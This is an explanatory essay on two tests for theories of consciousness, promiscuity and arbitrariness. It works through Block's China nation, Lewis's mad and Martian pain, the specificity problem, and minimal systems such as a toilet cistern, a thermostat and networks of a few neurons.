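# Promiscuity and arbitrariness as tests for theories of consciousness

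## What the two tests ask of a theory of consciousness

A theory of consciousness is an account of what must happen in a system for it to have experiences. Anil Seth and Tim Bayne counted 22 neurobiological theories in 2022, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) reports their observation that theories seem to multiply as data accumulate, rather than being ruled out. Because experiments have eliminated few theories, philosophers and scientists also judge them by what they imply about systems that nobody has experimented on. This can reveal two faults, promiscuity and arbitrariness. A theory is promiscuous if it implies that things like toilets and thermostats have experiences, and arbitrary if it ties experience to a peculiar structure without explaining why that structure should matter.

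In this debate, "consciousness" and "experience" both mean that there is something it is like, from the inside, to be a system or to be in a state. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) defines the term by example. The sting of a pinched hand, thirst and a tune hummed silently are all conscious. The early visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on the retina is mental but not conscious, and so is the knowledge that pomegranates are red when one isn't thinking about them. Schwitzgebel holds that shared examples are enough to fix the subject, though he concedes that this may look unrigorous. Defining the term by example also leaves open which systems are conscious, as the two tests require. If "conscious" simply meant "responsive to its surroundings", a thermostat would be conscious by definition.

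A theory of consciousness can answer two questions. The first is which of a person's states are conscious, and the second is whether newborns, crabs, computers, plants or other systems have any experiences at all. To study the first, an experimenter can flash a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, follow it with a pattern, and compare the volunteer's brain activity on trials where they report the word with trials where they report only the pattern. Applying this evidence to crabs requires further argument. As Albantakis points out, researchers can validate a theory only on human experience, and in practice only on healthy adults who can report it.

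Schwitzgebel illustrates the gap with the octopus, whose nervous system is spread through its body and often works in parts that do not send information to a shared centre. Even if researchers established that a human thought is conscious exactly when the brain makes it widely available to its other processes, they would not know whether something in an octopus's arm, never passed on to the rest of the animal, is felt. Theories modelled on people are also hard to apply to other systems, because those systems are unlikely to have exactly the human architecture. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this related difficulty the specificity problem in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021).

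### The two tests

Both tests concern a theory's answer about systems. They apply to its manifestation condition, which is whatever must hold of a system, according to the theory, for experience to occur in it. If C stands for the condition, the theory has the form "a system x has experiences if and only if C is true of x". The tests are then these:

- A theory fails the test for promiscuity if C is true of some system that seems plainly to have no experiences, such as a toilet or a thermostat.
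- A theory fails the test for arbitrariness if it offers no reason why C, and not some near variant of C, should make the difference between experience and none, as with the made-up law "only brains with a six-layered cortex have experiences".

The made-up law does very well on promiscuity, since it excludes toilets and everything else without a cortex. But the neocortex of mammals has six layers, the brains of birds are built differently, and the law doesn't explain why six layers bring experience when five would not. A theory that everything that regulates some quantity has experiences is simple and names no odd structure, but it implies that thermostats have experiences. A law that all and only things with float valves have experiences would be both promiscuous and arbitrary.

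Both tests rely on a judgement that the theory itself does not supply, such as the conviction that a toilet has no inner life. People hold theories to this conviction even though nobody has confirmed it by measurement, and researchers trust such judgements enough to calibrate with them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, uses the thermostat as its paradigm negative case. The thermostat gets two of 37 indicators, "with considerable charity", for scaling its responses and for a kind of self-regulation. The resulting probability of consciousness is 0.000, and the paper counts this as a check that the framework has passed. This is reasonable as calibration, but it is not evidence that thermostats feel nothing, because the check assumes it.

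### Four theories

According to global workspace theory, a mind has many specialised processes, such as those that parse speech or steer the fingers, which mostly work in isolation from one another. Some information is broadcast to many of them at once, which makes it available for speech, memory, planning and action. The theory holds that this broadcast makes the information conscious. In the dominant version, by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, entry to the workspace is all or nothing.

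According to higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. An injured foot may cause a state that makes a person limp, but the person feels pain only if another state represents the first. Versions of the theory differ on how sophisticated this self-representation has to be.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory mainly for vision. Signals from the eye first pass forward through a series of visual areas, and the theory treats this stage as unconscious. It holds that perception becomes conscious when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the result never reaches the processes that control speech.

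Integrated information theory (IIT) begins with experience. Its proponents, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, list properties they think every experience has and infer what a physical system must be like to support them. They conclude that experience is irreducible cause-effect power, meaning that the parts of the system must affect one another in a way that would be lost if the system were divided. A quantity called phi measures this loss. Albantakis gives the cerebellum as an example. It has more neurons than the cortex, but according to IIT it contributes nothing to experience because its wiring is modular and runs mostly in one direction.

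Global workspace and higher-order theories are usually functionalist, meaning that they explain consciousness by what the parts of a system do for one another, not by what the parts are made of. A theorist can read recurrent processing theory that way too, or as a claim about living brains in particular. According to IIT, by contrast, two machines that carry out the same computation can have different amounts of phi if their parts are wired differently, so one can have experiences while the other has none.

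### Block's nation and Lewis's Martian

Both tests descend from arguments about functionalism in the philosophy of mind of the 1970s and 1980s. Functionalism holds that a state is a pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates a simple version with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state S1, a dime produces a Coke and the machine stays in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. One might call S1 a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel. Block adds that no functionalist believes this of a Coke machine, but functionalists do make the corresponding claim about a far longer table of states, inputs and outputs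 that describes a person.

Block then imagines the people of China carrying out the longer table, after their government agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one line of the table. When satellites overhead display a certain letter and a certain signal comes in, the citizen sends a specified signal and changes the letter. Radio links connect the system to an artificial body. For that hour the nation has the functional organisation of a person, so functionalism implies that it has a person's pains, in addition to anything the citizens feel. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system.

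His case rests on more than this doubt. He admits that a brain seems intuitively no more likely to have experiences than a crowd does. But people know from their own case that brains can have experiences, and they have no such knowledge about nations. The artificial body's winces would not be good evidence either, because its builders designed it to mimic human winces.

Block calls this fault liberalism, "ascribing mental properties to things that do not in fact have them". The reverse fault is chauvinism, withholding mental properties from things that have them. His example is the view that pain is identical with a particular brain state, which would exclude any creature that feels pain without a brain. Promiscuity is liberalism about experience, but the emphasis shifts from complex systems to simple ones. Block's nation is at least as complex as the mind it copies, whereas toilets and thermostats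 are a problem for a theory because they are so simple.

Much of Block's paper examines functionalist attempts to deny that the nation has mental states. To exclude swarms of bees, Hilary Putnam had stipulated in 1967 that a creature capable of pain cannot be divided into parts that each have the organisation of a creature that can feel pain. Block calls such stipulations ad hoc and tests an improved version with a thought experiment. In a distant region, people smaller than electrons fly ships to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. A colonist from Earth settles there, eats the food and breathes the air, and after a few years consists mostly of ships. The colonist's synapses work as before, and Block sees no reason to think that the colonist feels any less. Yet a rule against minds that owe their organisation to smaller minds would imply that neither the colonist nor the nation feels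 pain.

The other remedy is to base the table on scientific psychology, so that it fits only systems whose internal workings are like those of humans. That may exclude the nation, but it also excludes Martians who talk, trade and complain of headaches but have a different underlying psychology. Denying them minds for that reason would be chauvinism. Block concludes that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

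David Lewis approached the problem through two imagined sufferers. His Martian reacts to pain as humans do, but has a hydraulic mind, and his pain consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet. His madman is a human in the ordinary brain state for pain, but in him that state has none of its usual causes and effects. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis thinks a credible theory should allow that both are in pain. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) summarises the difficulty: functionalism cannot accommodate the madman, because his state does not play the role of pain, and the theory that pain is a brain state cannot accommodate the Martian.

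Lewis proposes that a creature is in pain when it is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. For the madman that population is humanity, and for the Martian it is Martians. Lewis picks out the population by weighing four considerations: it should be us, since the concept is ours; the creature should belong to it; the creature should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. "Pain is a feeling", Lewis writes in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), and he takes a theory of what makes a state pain to be also a theory of how that state feels.

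The solution gives the verdicts Lewis wanted on both creatures by making the madman's pain depend partly on how other people's brain states usually behave. Even if this leaves no one out, one can ask why other people's brain states should matter to whether he hurts. The test for arbitrariness is whether there is a reason for such a condition.

### Why arbitrariness is not chauvinism

A chauvinist theory wrongly excludes some conscious systems, whereas an arbitrary theory may classify every system correctly. Suppose mammals happen to be the only things in the universe that have experiences. Then the law about six-layered cortex picks out all and only the conscious systems, so it is neither liberal nor chauvinist in Block's sense. But it still does nothing to explain what six layers have to do with experience.

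A theory can also be chauvinist without being arbitrary. A theorist might argue that every experience is a kind of silent report, that reports require language, and that only language users therefore have experiences. If babies feel pain, this theory is badly chauvinist. But it is not arbitrary, because the theorist has given a reason for drawing the line at language, and critics can attack that reason. Critics can charge a theory with arbitrariness after reading only the theory and the case for it, but to show that it is chauvinist they have to find a conscious system that it excludes, which may require hard-won facts about babies or octopuses.

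Theories that avoid arbitrariness by being simple have trouble with the promiscuity test. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), observe that most functional theories rest on roles "elegant enough for a simple system to satisfy", because simplicity counts in a theory's favour. A theory could also require a minimum of complexity, but *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which ties experience to the way a system's own past reshapes its later choices, rejects a threshold introduced "solely to exclude simple adaptive systems". The paper accepts that a bacterium would have a minimal form of experience if it robustly met the theory's conditions.

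The conditions that theorists add to exclude toilets often look arbitrary, but without them a theory tends to count toilets as conscious.

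## First step: write the theory as a condition and choose its level of detail

Both tests require a theory to be written in the form "any system that does M is conscious", where M is a mechanism or process. Many theories are not stated this way because they aim to explain only which of a person's states are conscious. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) use a checklist to compare 13 theories and ask for a clear scope. They note that theories are not always clear even about whether they address the contents of consciousness or the difference between being awake and being anaesthetised.

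A model can explain human data without implying anything about which systems are conscious. In binocular rivalry, a person's eyes receive incompatible pictures, say a cat and a house, and the person sees one for a few seconds and then the other. A network of six model neurons can explain the alternation. Doerig and colleagues count it as a model of rivalry and not of consciousness, and nobody infers that the network sees a house. To infer that, a theorist would have to add that anything with this mechanism has experiences, a claim that does not follow from the rivalry data.

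The added claim is that M is sufficient for consciousness. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, calls a feature necessary for consciousness if every conscious experience has it, and sufficient if no unconscious process has it. The test for promiscuity needs only the sufficiency claim. If a theorist claims merely that consciousness requires M, a toilet that does M is not a counterexample, because it may lack something else that consciousness requires. But that theorist has not yet said what is sufficient for consciousness.

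Integrated information theory already has the universal form. Recurrent processing theory usually does not. Schwitzgebel describes it as a conjecture about human consciousness that draws mainly on studies of human and monkey vision. Laptops run recurrent functions all the time, but that matters only if the theory is generalised beyond humans, which its supporters have mostly not done.

### Cautious and ambitious readings

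Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, distinguishes a cautious and an ambitious reading of global workspace theory. The evidence for the theory comes from people who can report what they perceive, and the cautious reading is limited to such people. On this reading, when a representation enters the workspace of a healthy adult who can report their experiences, it becomes conscious. This implies nothing about newborns, patients in a minimally conscious state or bees.

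On the ambitious reading, entering a global workspace makes a representation conscious in any system that has one. Birch sees a hint of sympathy for this reading in a 2017 article on machine consciousness by Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider. Their example, as Schwitzgebel presents it, is a machine such as a self-driving car with several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub. If the simplest version of the theory is true of every system, that car is conscious.

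Only the ambitious reading can fail the tests. The cautious reading cannot be promiscuous, because it attributes experience only to humans. It also does not draw an arbitrary line around humanity, because it leaves open whether bees have experiences. A theorist who added that bees have none would have a new theory, and would need to explain why only humans qualify.

The ambitious reading also needs more detail than the theory supplies. Following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, Birch asks what happens if one of the systems that receive the broadcast, such as the one for speech, stops working, and then another. If any broadcast network is enough for consciousness, very simple robots are conscious, but if the network must include every receiver humans have, no animal without language is conscious. Birch sees no principled way to decide which receivers are dispensable. Deciding would require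 already knowing which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious, and the theory was supposed to tell us that.

### Retreating to humans

Suppose an engineer builds a simple robot with a workspace, and a theorist agrees that the workspace is genuine but the robot feels nothing. The theorist can still restrict the theory to people. Shevlin considers this move in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. He allows that it may be reasonable, but the theory then no longer explains what consciousness is. At best it describes part of the mechanism in humans, because if a workspace gives rise to consciousness in people but not in the robot, people must have something else as well.

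M now suffices for experience only together with some addition, X, which the theorist has not specified. X might be a metabolism, general intelligence or a very large number of neurons. Leaving it unspecified only postpones the tests, because they apply to the completed condition once somebody says what X is. If engineers can easily build X, a simple robot could again meet the condition. If only brains have X, the theorist needs to give a reason why it matters.

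Theorists who think consciousness depends on biological mechanisms that nobody yet understands can avoid confident claims about robots without contradicting themselves. Shevlin points out that this option isn't open to someone who identifies consciousness with a known kind of information processing. That theorist may not know whether a bee has a workspace, but has to accept that if it does, it is conscious.

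*Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2020) objects that this treats the theories unfairly. It argues that all of them except integrated information theory are meant to supplement neuroscience and explain why brain-like systems are conscious, so a critic who removes the brain is attacking a straw man. The theorists may well intend this, but then "brain-like" is part of the condition, and someone must say how similar to a brain a system has to be.

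Ludwig argues that no theory will ever cover every possible conscious system, and that researchers should stop looking for one. They should instead treat features such as a global workspace as markers of consciousness, each of which supports conclusions about a limited range of systems. One of Ludwig's counterexamples to a general workspace theory comes from recent work by Block. Infants' colour perception shows habituation, which is a plausible sign of experience, but Block argues that infants do not broadcast this information globally. A marker cannot be promiscuous or arbitrary in the sense of the two tests, because it is only evidence of experience. Researchers still need grounds for trusting a marker in an octopus, and the marker leaves open what makes the octopus conscious.

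### The specificity problem

A theorist who keeps the ambitious reading has to decide how much of the human mechanism to include in M. This choice gives rise to the specificity problem that Shevlin described in 2021. Dehaene's formulations differ on this. He wrote in 2014 that "consciousness is just brain-wide information sharing", and also that the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. An animal that shares information throughout its brain but cannot report anything fits the first description but not the second.

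Higher-order theory has the same difficulty. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem*, a summary of Shevlin's paper, asks how sophisticated a system's representation of itself must be. The system might only need to register which changes in sensory input come from its own movements. Or it might have to judge how confident it is in its beliefs, or to understand minds in general, including its own.

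Shevlin surveys four responses. Conservatism, which has few supporters, includes most or all of the human details in M, so only people and perhaps a few other species qualify. Liberalism describes M as generally as possible. Shevlin's counterexample to liberalism is a network of computers that keep their clocks in step using the Network Time Protocol. They share information throughout the network in an extremely simple way, and most people dismiss the idea that the network is conscious.

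Incrementalism treats consciousness as a matter of degree, so a fish can be conscious, but less so than a person. This conflicts with the common conviction that experience is either present or absent. It also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the incrementalist still has to say whether the clock network has a very small amount of experience or none.

Carruthers defends rejectionism, the view that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. Shevlin rejects this view but admits he has no adequate answer to it. The blogger suspects that incrementalism and rejectionism are one position under two definitions. But they differ on whether someone who calls a fish slightly conscious has stated a fact about the fish. Shevlin prefers to look for behavioural signs of consciousness first and consult the theories afterwards.

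### One condition at three levels of detail

The workspace condition can serve as an example. Here are three ways to write it:

- **Hub wording:** any system is conscious if it has a hub that takes in signals and sends them on to several receivers.
- **Architecture wording:** any system is conscious if it has such a hub, specialised modules that compete for access to it, a memory, and attention that influences which module wins.
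- **Anatomical wording:** any system is conscious if it has the human network of frontal and parietal cortex that does this work in people.

The four example systems are a bee, an octopus, a healthy human adult and a small circuit. In the circuit, a light sensor and a heat sensor feed a relay, which passes their signals to a lamp, a fan and a counter.

| | Hub wording | Architecture wording | Anatomical wording |
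|---|---|---|---|
| Small circuit | Conscious | Not as built, but a few parts might be enough | Not covered |
| Bee | Conscious | Probably conscious | Not covered |
| Octopus | Conscious, perhaps in several places | Probably conscious, but unclear for the arms | Not covered |
| Person | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |

According to Birch, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that a region of the insect brain called the central complex uses several senses to model the moving animal in its surroundings, and sends its output to the motor systems. If they are right, the bee qualifies under the hub wording. An octopus may contain several hubs, since its arms do so much of their own processing.

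The architecture wording requires more evidence. Schwitzgebel describes bees that learn, sometimes by watching each other, to pull a string to get sugar solution from behind Plexiglas, and octopuses that learn to unscrew jars for food. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who base a theory of consciousness on open-ended learning of this kind, think it goes together with attention and with information available throughout the system. Those who accept this will probably say that both animals meet the condition. But the status of information that an octopus's arm never passes on is unclear, because that information has not competed for access to any central hub.

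The hub wording is simple, but the small circuit satisfies it. The anatomical wording covers no circuits, but it also doesn't cover an octopus whose modules compete, remember and attend just as a person's do, and it gives no reason why frontal and parietal cortex should matter apart from what they do. If the theorist adds "and only such systems" to make it a definition of consciousness, it resembles the law about six-layered cortex.

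The terms of the architecture wording raise the specificity problem again, even though the wording looks like a sensible compromise. If the circuit is given a register that stores the last signal, a rule that lets only the stronger signal through and a dial that favours one sensor, it has memory, competition and attention of a kind. To exclude it, the theorist must require richer memory or more flexible attention, and then say how rich or how flexible. Each answer needs a reason and moves the wording closer to the human case.

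Experiments on healthy adults cannot show which wording is correct, because the hub, the architecture and the anatomy all occur together in them. A masking experiment that supports one wording supports the others equally. Birch goes further in another paper, which assumes that consciousness is a physical property that people can identify only by investigation. On that assumption, Birch argues, the word "consciousness" may not refer determinately to any one of several properties that occur together in fully conscious humans but often occur separately in other animals.

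To show that a less demanding condition is enough for consciousness, researchers need subjects who meet it but not the more demanding ones, and those subjects usually cannot report their experiences. The neuroscientist Björn Merker holds that the midbrain can support consciousness without the cortex. His evidence includes children born with hydranencephaly, a disorder that destroys much of the cortex. He interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails, which described children who seemed to recognise people and respond to them with emotion. Critics reply that some cortex usually remains and may explain the behaviour. They also cite blindsight, in which people with an intact midbrain but a damaged visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess better than chance what is there.

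Birch calls this general problem the dilemma of demandingness. There is good evidence from humans that demanding conditions suffice for consciousness, but those conditions settle little about animals. The easier the conditions are to meet, the weaker the evidence that they suffice. A theorist could attach a probability to each wording instead of choosing one. That is an honest way to express uncertainty about whether a bee is conscious, but the theorist still has to test each wording separately for promiscuity and arbitrariness.

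### What counts as meeting the condition

Even after a theorist settles the wording of the condition, people can disagree about which physical objects satisfy it. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, argues that a functionalist needs to explain both what organisation consciousness requires and what it takes to implement that organisation. Most work has gone into the first question.

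Shiller represents an organisation as a list of claims with blank labels. A typical claim is that if part A is in state X, part B is in state Y and input C arrives, then A changes to state U. Because the labels are blank, either neurons or silicon chips can fill them. Comparing an object with the list requires a scheme, which Shiller calls a carving, that divides the object into parts and specifies which physical arrangements count as which states. On a fully liberal account, the object implements the organisation if at least one carving makes every claim on the list true.

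This condition is too easy to satisfy. As a toilet cistern fills, the water passes through a series of levels and never repeats one. If we list the successive states of a working brain over the same period and count each water level as the brain state at the same moment, the cistern goes through the brain's whole sequence. A functionalist can answer that an organisation also includes what would have happened if the inputs or the starting state had been different, and the cistern matches only one history.

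Shiller's examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a grid of numbered, reflective cells faces a mirror. As light bounces back and forth, each cell shows deeper and deeper reflections of the grid, so its pattern at any moment is unique and records the whole grid's history. With enough cells, we can pair each part of a brain with a cell, label the cell's starting pattern with that part's starting state, and label each later pattern with the state the part would have reached. This works for any starting state, and the labels never conflict because the patterns never recur. The grid therefore satisfies all the claims that describe a deterministic brain.

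Another example is the Number Mapper, a computer with three registers and an enormous table. The registers hold one number for everything a person perceives at a moment, one for the total state of the brain, and one for the resulting behaviour. The computer looks up the first two numbers in the table and writes down the next brain state and the behaviour. It reacts correctly to every input, but its inner state is a single number, and the brain's "parts" exist only in a scheme for interpreting that number. Shiller concedes that the visible universe does not contain enough material to build it. But if one agrees that such a machine would feel nothing, the example still shows that the liberal account is wrong about what implementation is.

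Functionalists can limit which carvings count. One proposal is that the material of each part must be connected, which would exclude Block's nation because its citizens are scattered. Another is that no piece of material may belong to two parts, which would exclude the Number Mapper. A third, naturalness, would rule out gerrymandered parts and states, including those in the mirror grid. Shiller warns that the rules about connection and overlap might also exclude human brains, since nobody yet knows how the brain's functional parts are laid out. Naturalness comes in degrees with no obvious cutoff, so the theorist again has to choose one and justify it.

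Shiller thinks these proposals share a core idea he calls integrity. The physical arrangements that make up a part and determine its state should belong together independently of the role the theory gives them. Integrity might also require that parts cause their own changes and consist of much the same material over time. Neurons stimulate one another directly and last for years. The numbers that represent an artificial neural network stay in memory until a processor alters them, and may occupy different memory cells from one run to the next. A computer might therefore have the right organisation but implement it in the wrong way. However, Shiller finds the case for each new requirement somewhat weak if it rests on integrity alone.

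Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that the algorithm an object counts as running depends on three choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which of its features are inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. Suppose a blind user types a sum into a laptop, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and speaks it. For this user, the system running the relevant algorithm includes both the laptop and the robot, but someone watching the screen might count only the laptop. The user's purposes can settle these choices for ordinary computers, but Percy argues that they cannot settle whether a system is conscious, because the user's point of view is itself an example of what the theory has to explain.

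Percy concludes that theorists who equate consciousness with running an algorithm are under pressure to weaken one of three attractive features of their theories. They can give the algorithm less of a causal role, make consciousness depend more on what a system is made of, or count so many systems as conscious that they approach panpsychism, the view that experience is found throughout nature. Percy thinks certain complex algorithms might escape this trilemma, but not the ones theorists have specified so far.

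## Testing for promiscuity: build the simplest system that qualifies

Once a theorist has stated a condition M and what counts as meeting it, a critic can test M for promiscuity by describing the simplest system that meets it. The critic starts with a system that clearly meets M, such as a person, and removes everything M does not require. If M does not require language, the critic removes language. If M requires several receivers but no particular number, the critic keeps two. Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, calls what remains a minimal system, and argues that any theory with a principled account of consciousness must have one. The critic then asks whether anyone can believe that this system has experiences.

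A minimal system can be large, because a trillion identical parts wired in a repeating pattern may be as simple to describe as a handful of neurons. The best-known counterexample to integrated information theory is a large, repetitive system of this kind.

### The trivial realisation argument

Shevlin sets out the reasoning behind the test in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

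1. According to theory T, implementing mechanism M is enough for a system to have conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that implements M.
3. S is not conscious.
4. Therefore M is not enough for consciousness, and T is false.

The argument is valid, so a defender of T has to reject a premise. The premise that M is enough for consciousness comes from T itself, but only if T is read ambitiously. The premise that someone could build S is about engineering. Shevlin calls a system simple if a computer scientist could build or design it without much difficulty, and one of his examples is a robot that takes a weekend to build. The premise that S is not conscious is a judgement, which a theorist may deny, as Tononi does when critics confront him with minimal systems that satisfy his own theory.

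Shevlin does not construct S for each theory, and he admits that some theories are too loosely specified for anyone to prove that a simple version is possible. He asks what would follow if it were, but he also gives a reason to expect that it is. Most of these theories identify consciousness with a fairly general process, such as sharing information widely or paying attention to it. If engineers can implement that process separately from drives, general intelligence and the ability to sense and move, they can put it into a system that lacks almost everything people associate with minds. But perhaps nobody can build flexible attention without also building a good deal of intelligence, in which case the simple system is impossible and the theory passes the test.

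### A toilet cistern

Flushing a toilet empties its cistern. A float drops with the water, and the arm attached to it opens a valve. As water flows in, the float rises and the arm gradually closes the valve, until the flow stops at the set point. If h is the height of the water, T the set point and k a constant that depends on the valve, the inflow is roughly k(T − h) when h is below T and zero otherwise.

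This device meets several conditions that sound as though they might have something to do with minds:

- **Feedback.** The inflow changes the water level, and the water level changes the inflow.
- **A causal loop.** The float moves the valve, the valve lets in water, and the water moves the float, so each part affects itself by way of the others.
- **A state that tracks the world.** The float is high when the water is high, and it would have been lower if the water had been lower. It can even go wrong. A punctured float sinks, and the valve then stays open although the cistern is full.
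- **Comparison with a target.** The inflow depends on the difference between the actual level and the set point. Nothing in the cistern stores T as a number. On an old model, a plumber changes it by bending the arm.

The cistern meets these four conditions however we label its states, because its float physically pushes the valve. The earlier match between its water levels and the successive states of a brain existed only in our labelling scheme. A theory on which any one of the four conditions, or all four together, is enough for experience therefore implies that toilets have experiences.

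The cistern fails other conditions. It has no workspace, since a single sensor controls a single valve and nothing competes for access. It has no memory beyond the present water level, so two cisterns filled to the same height behave alike regardless of their history. It does not learn, because repeated flushing does not change the set point, apart from wear, and it does not predict the next flush.

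Whether the cistern satisfies higher-order theory depends on what counts as a representation. The valve's position varies reliably with the float's, which varies reliably with the water level. If reliable variation is enough for representation, the valve represents the float's state, so the cistern represents one of its own states. Higher-order theorists require more than reliable variation, but they have to say what else is needed. Similarly, a recurrent processing theorist can point out that the cistern has a loop but no perceptual stages, and then has to explain what makes a stage perceptual.

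Some of the missing features are easy to add. If the float also rings a bell and moves a dial, its signal goes to three receivers.

A thermostat is equally simple, but its loop closes only through the air in the room. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) describes it as a network of two neurons. A sensory neuron responds to the temperature and connects to an output neuron, which switches the heater on or off. No signal passes back from the output neuron to the sensory one, so the network is feedforward. The thermostat therefore counts as conscious under a theory that requires only a loop between perception and action, but not under one that requires loops inside the network. Whether the cistern's loop is internal depends on whether the water is part of the system or part of its surroundings, and a theory can't settle this unless it says where systems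 end.

### Networks of fewer than ten neurons

The description of the thermostat comes from a wider argument. Herzog and colleagues claim that for each of the models of consciousness they discuss, there is a very small neural network that has the required features but is not conscious. They call this the small network argument. Thirteen years later, Doerig and colleagues, with Herzog again among them, made it one of their criteria for judging theories and extended it to others, including global workspace theory. These are some of the networks:

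| What the theory requires | Smallest network described | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons, each connected to the other | Herzog and colleagues |
| A loop between perception and action | Two neurons, one sensing and one acting, as in a thermostat | Herzog and colleagues |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons | Herzog and colleagues |
| Resonant states with learning | Seven neurons | Herzog and colleagues |
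| Complex connectivity | Nine neurons in three clusters | Herzog and colleagues |
| A global workspace | Two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent hub | Doerig and colleagues |

The seven-neuron network is designed to meet the criteria of Stephen Grossberg's theory, which holds that conscious states are resonances between incoming signals and the brain's expectations. Three input neurons connect to three others, which compete until one wins. The winner's activity and the input then reinforce each other. The seventh neuron controls vigilance, which determines how closely an input must match an expectation. According to Herzog and colleagues, this network is enough to produce resonant states that allow learning, as well as the kind of working memory that another theorist, John Taylor, connected with consciousness.

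Herzog and colleagues designed the nine-neuron network to satisfy a proposal that Tononi and Gerald Edelman made in 1998, before integrated information theory. The proposal requires a cluster of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest of the network but has a rich repertoire of internal states. The network has three clusters of three neurons, and the connections between clusters can be as weak as desired. To make the repertoire rich, Herzog and colleagues give each neuron p bits, and so 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a cluster settle their first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. These times add up to less than 200 milliseconds however large p is, so the nine neurons can score arbitrarily high on the proposed measure. The measure does not exclude such neurons, although they are very unusual.

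Theorists who don't want to call such networks conscious usually say that something else is necessary too. Herzog and colleagues consider four candidates:

- **Attention.** A modeller can add this with one extra input from a second group of neurons, which may contain very few cells.
- **Cognition.** A pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without experiencing anything. Some experiments also suggest that attention and cognition can occur unconsciously in humans.
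- **Size.** Ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no better placed to produce consciousness than three.
- **Complexity.** The network of nine already has it by one published measure. Three neurons, each described by a single nonlinear equation, can also settle down, oscillate or behave chaotically.

Doerig and colleagues add that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the network behaves just like one neuron.

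The row of ten billion neurons shows that size alone is not enough for consciousness, but size might still matter in combination with the right wiring. Herzog and colleagues accept something close to this. They think recurrence, attention and complexity are probably parts of a sufficient condition that nobody has completed, and they offer their argument as a benchmark for future models, not as proof that science cannot explain consciousness. So a theorist can answer the objection from small networks by requiring both many neurons and a particular kind of wiring. The theorist then has to specify how many neurons and which wiring, and Albantakis objects to any minimum size that explains nothing and serves only to exclude awkward cases.

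Doerig and colleagues do not say how many neurons the hub of the workspace network needs. They also point out that critics can challenge workspace theory with systems that already exist. The immune system and the part of the nervous system that regulates the organs can both be seen as broadcasting information to many receivers, and workspace theorists do not regard either as conscious.

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that a brain attributes consciousness to itself because it contains a simplified model of its own attention. Doerig and colleagues think the small network argument probably does not apply to this theory, because the system must model what attention is, not just where it is directed, and that plausibly takes a fair amount of machinery. But they add that nobody has specified this machinery. If a model of attention turned out to be just a map of where processing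 is enhanced, a small network could contain one.

They find this pattern in several theories. They can build a precisely described mechanism from a few neurons, but if the description is vague, they cannot tell which systems besides humans have the mechanism. Predictive processing theory, for example, holds that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. A small network can do this if prediction means what it does in standard computer models. If it means whatever human brains do, the theory can't be applied to anything else. The test is therefore hardest on clearly stated theories, which is a reason not to credit a theory for escaping it.

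### A camera that monitors itself

Shevlin imagines a minimal system for higher-order theory. A computer scientist wants to implement the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, on which a mental state is conscious if and only if the system has a thought about it. She connects a video camera to a processing unit that builds a model of the surroundings. Then she adds a monitoring unit with symbols for the first unit's states, so that it can record that the system is currently in visual processing state V. The machine now represents its surroundings and also represents itself as representing them.

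Rosenthal's defenders can reply that the theory requires a thought about a mental state. They can say that the states of the camera system's visual unit are not sensations and the symbols in its monitoring unit are not thoughts, so the theory does not imply that the system is conscious.

Shevlin sees two difficulties with this reply. One is that it moves the problem to the question of what makes something a thought. Once theorists answer that, the computer scientist may be able to satisfy the new requirements with another simple machine. Doerig and colleagues describe the same problem by considering the two extreme answers. If a higher-order thought is merely the second stage of a two-stage computation, every two-stage program is conscious. But if it is a thought in the everyday human sense, the theorist has to explain which other creatures have anything equivalent.

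The other difficulty concerns theories that use technical terms. "Thought" is an ordinary word, and philosophers may reasonably need a separate theory to say what it means. But theorists introduced "global workspace" and "attention schema" largely to explain consciousness, so they are in a weaker position to say that a simple system lacks a real workspace in some sense that awaits further study. This seems right, but they can still define their terms more demandingly, as long as the definitions don't refer to consciousness. If "a real workspace" means one that makes information conscious, no system could refute the theory, because it would be true by definition.

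For anyone sure that the camera feels nothing, it is a counterexample to the claim that any internal monitoring is enough for consciousness. It does not refute Rosenthal's theory that thoughts about sensations are enough, because nobody has yet shown that a simple machine can have such thoughts.

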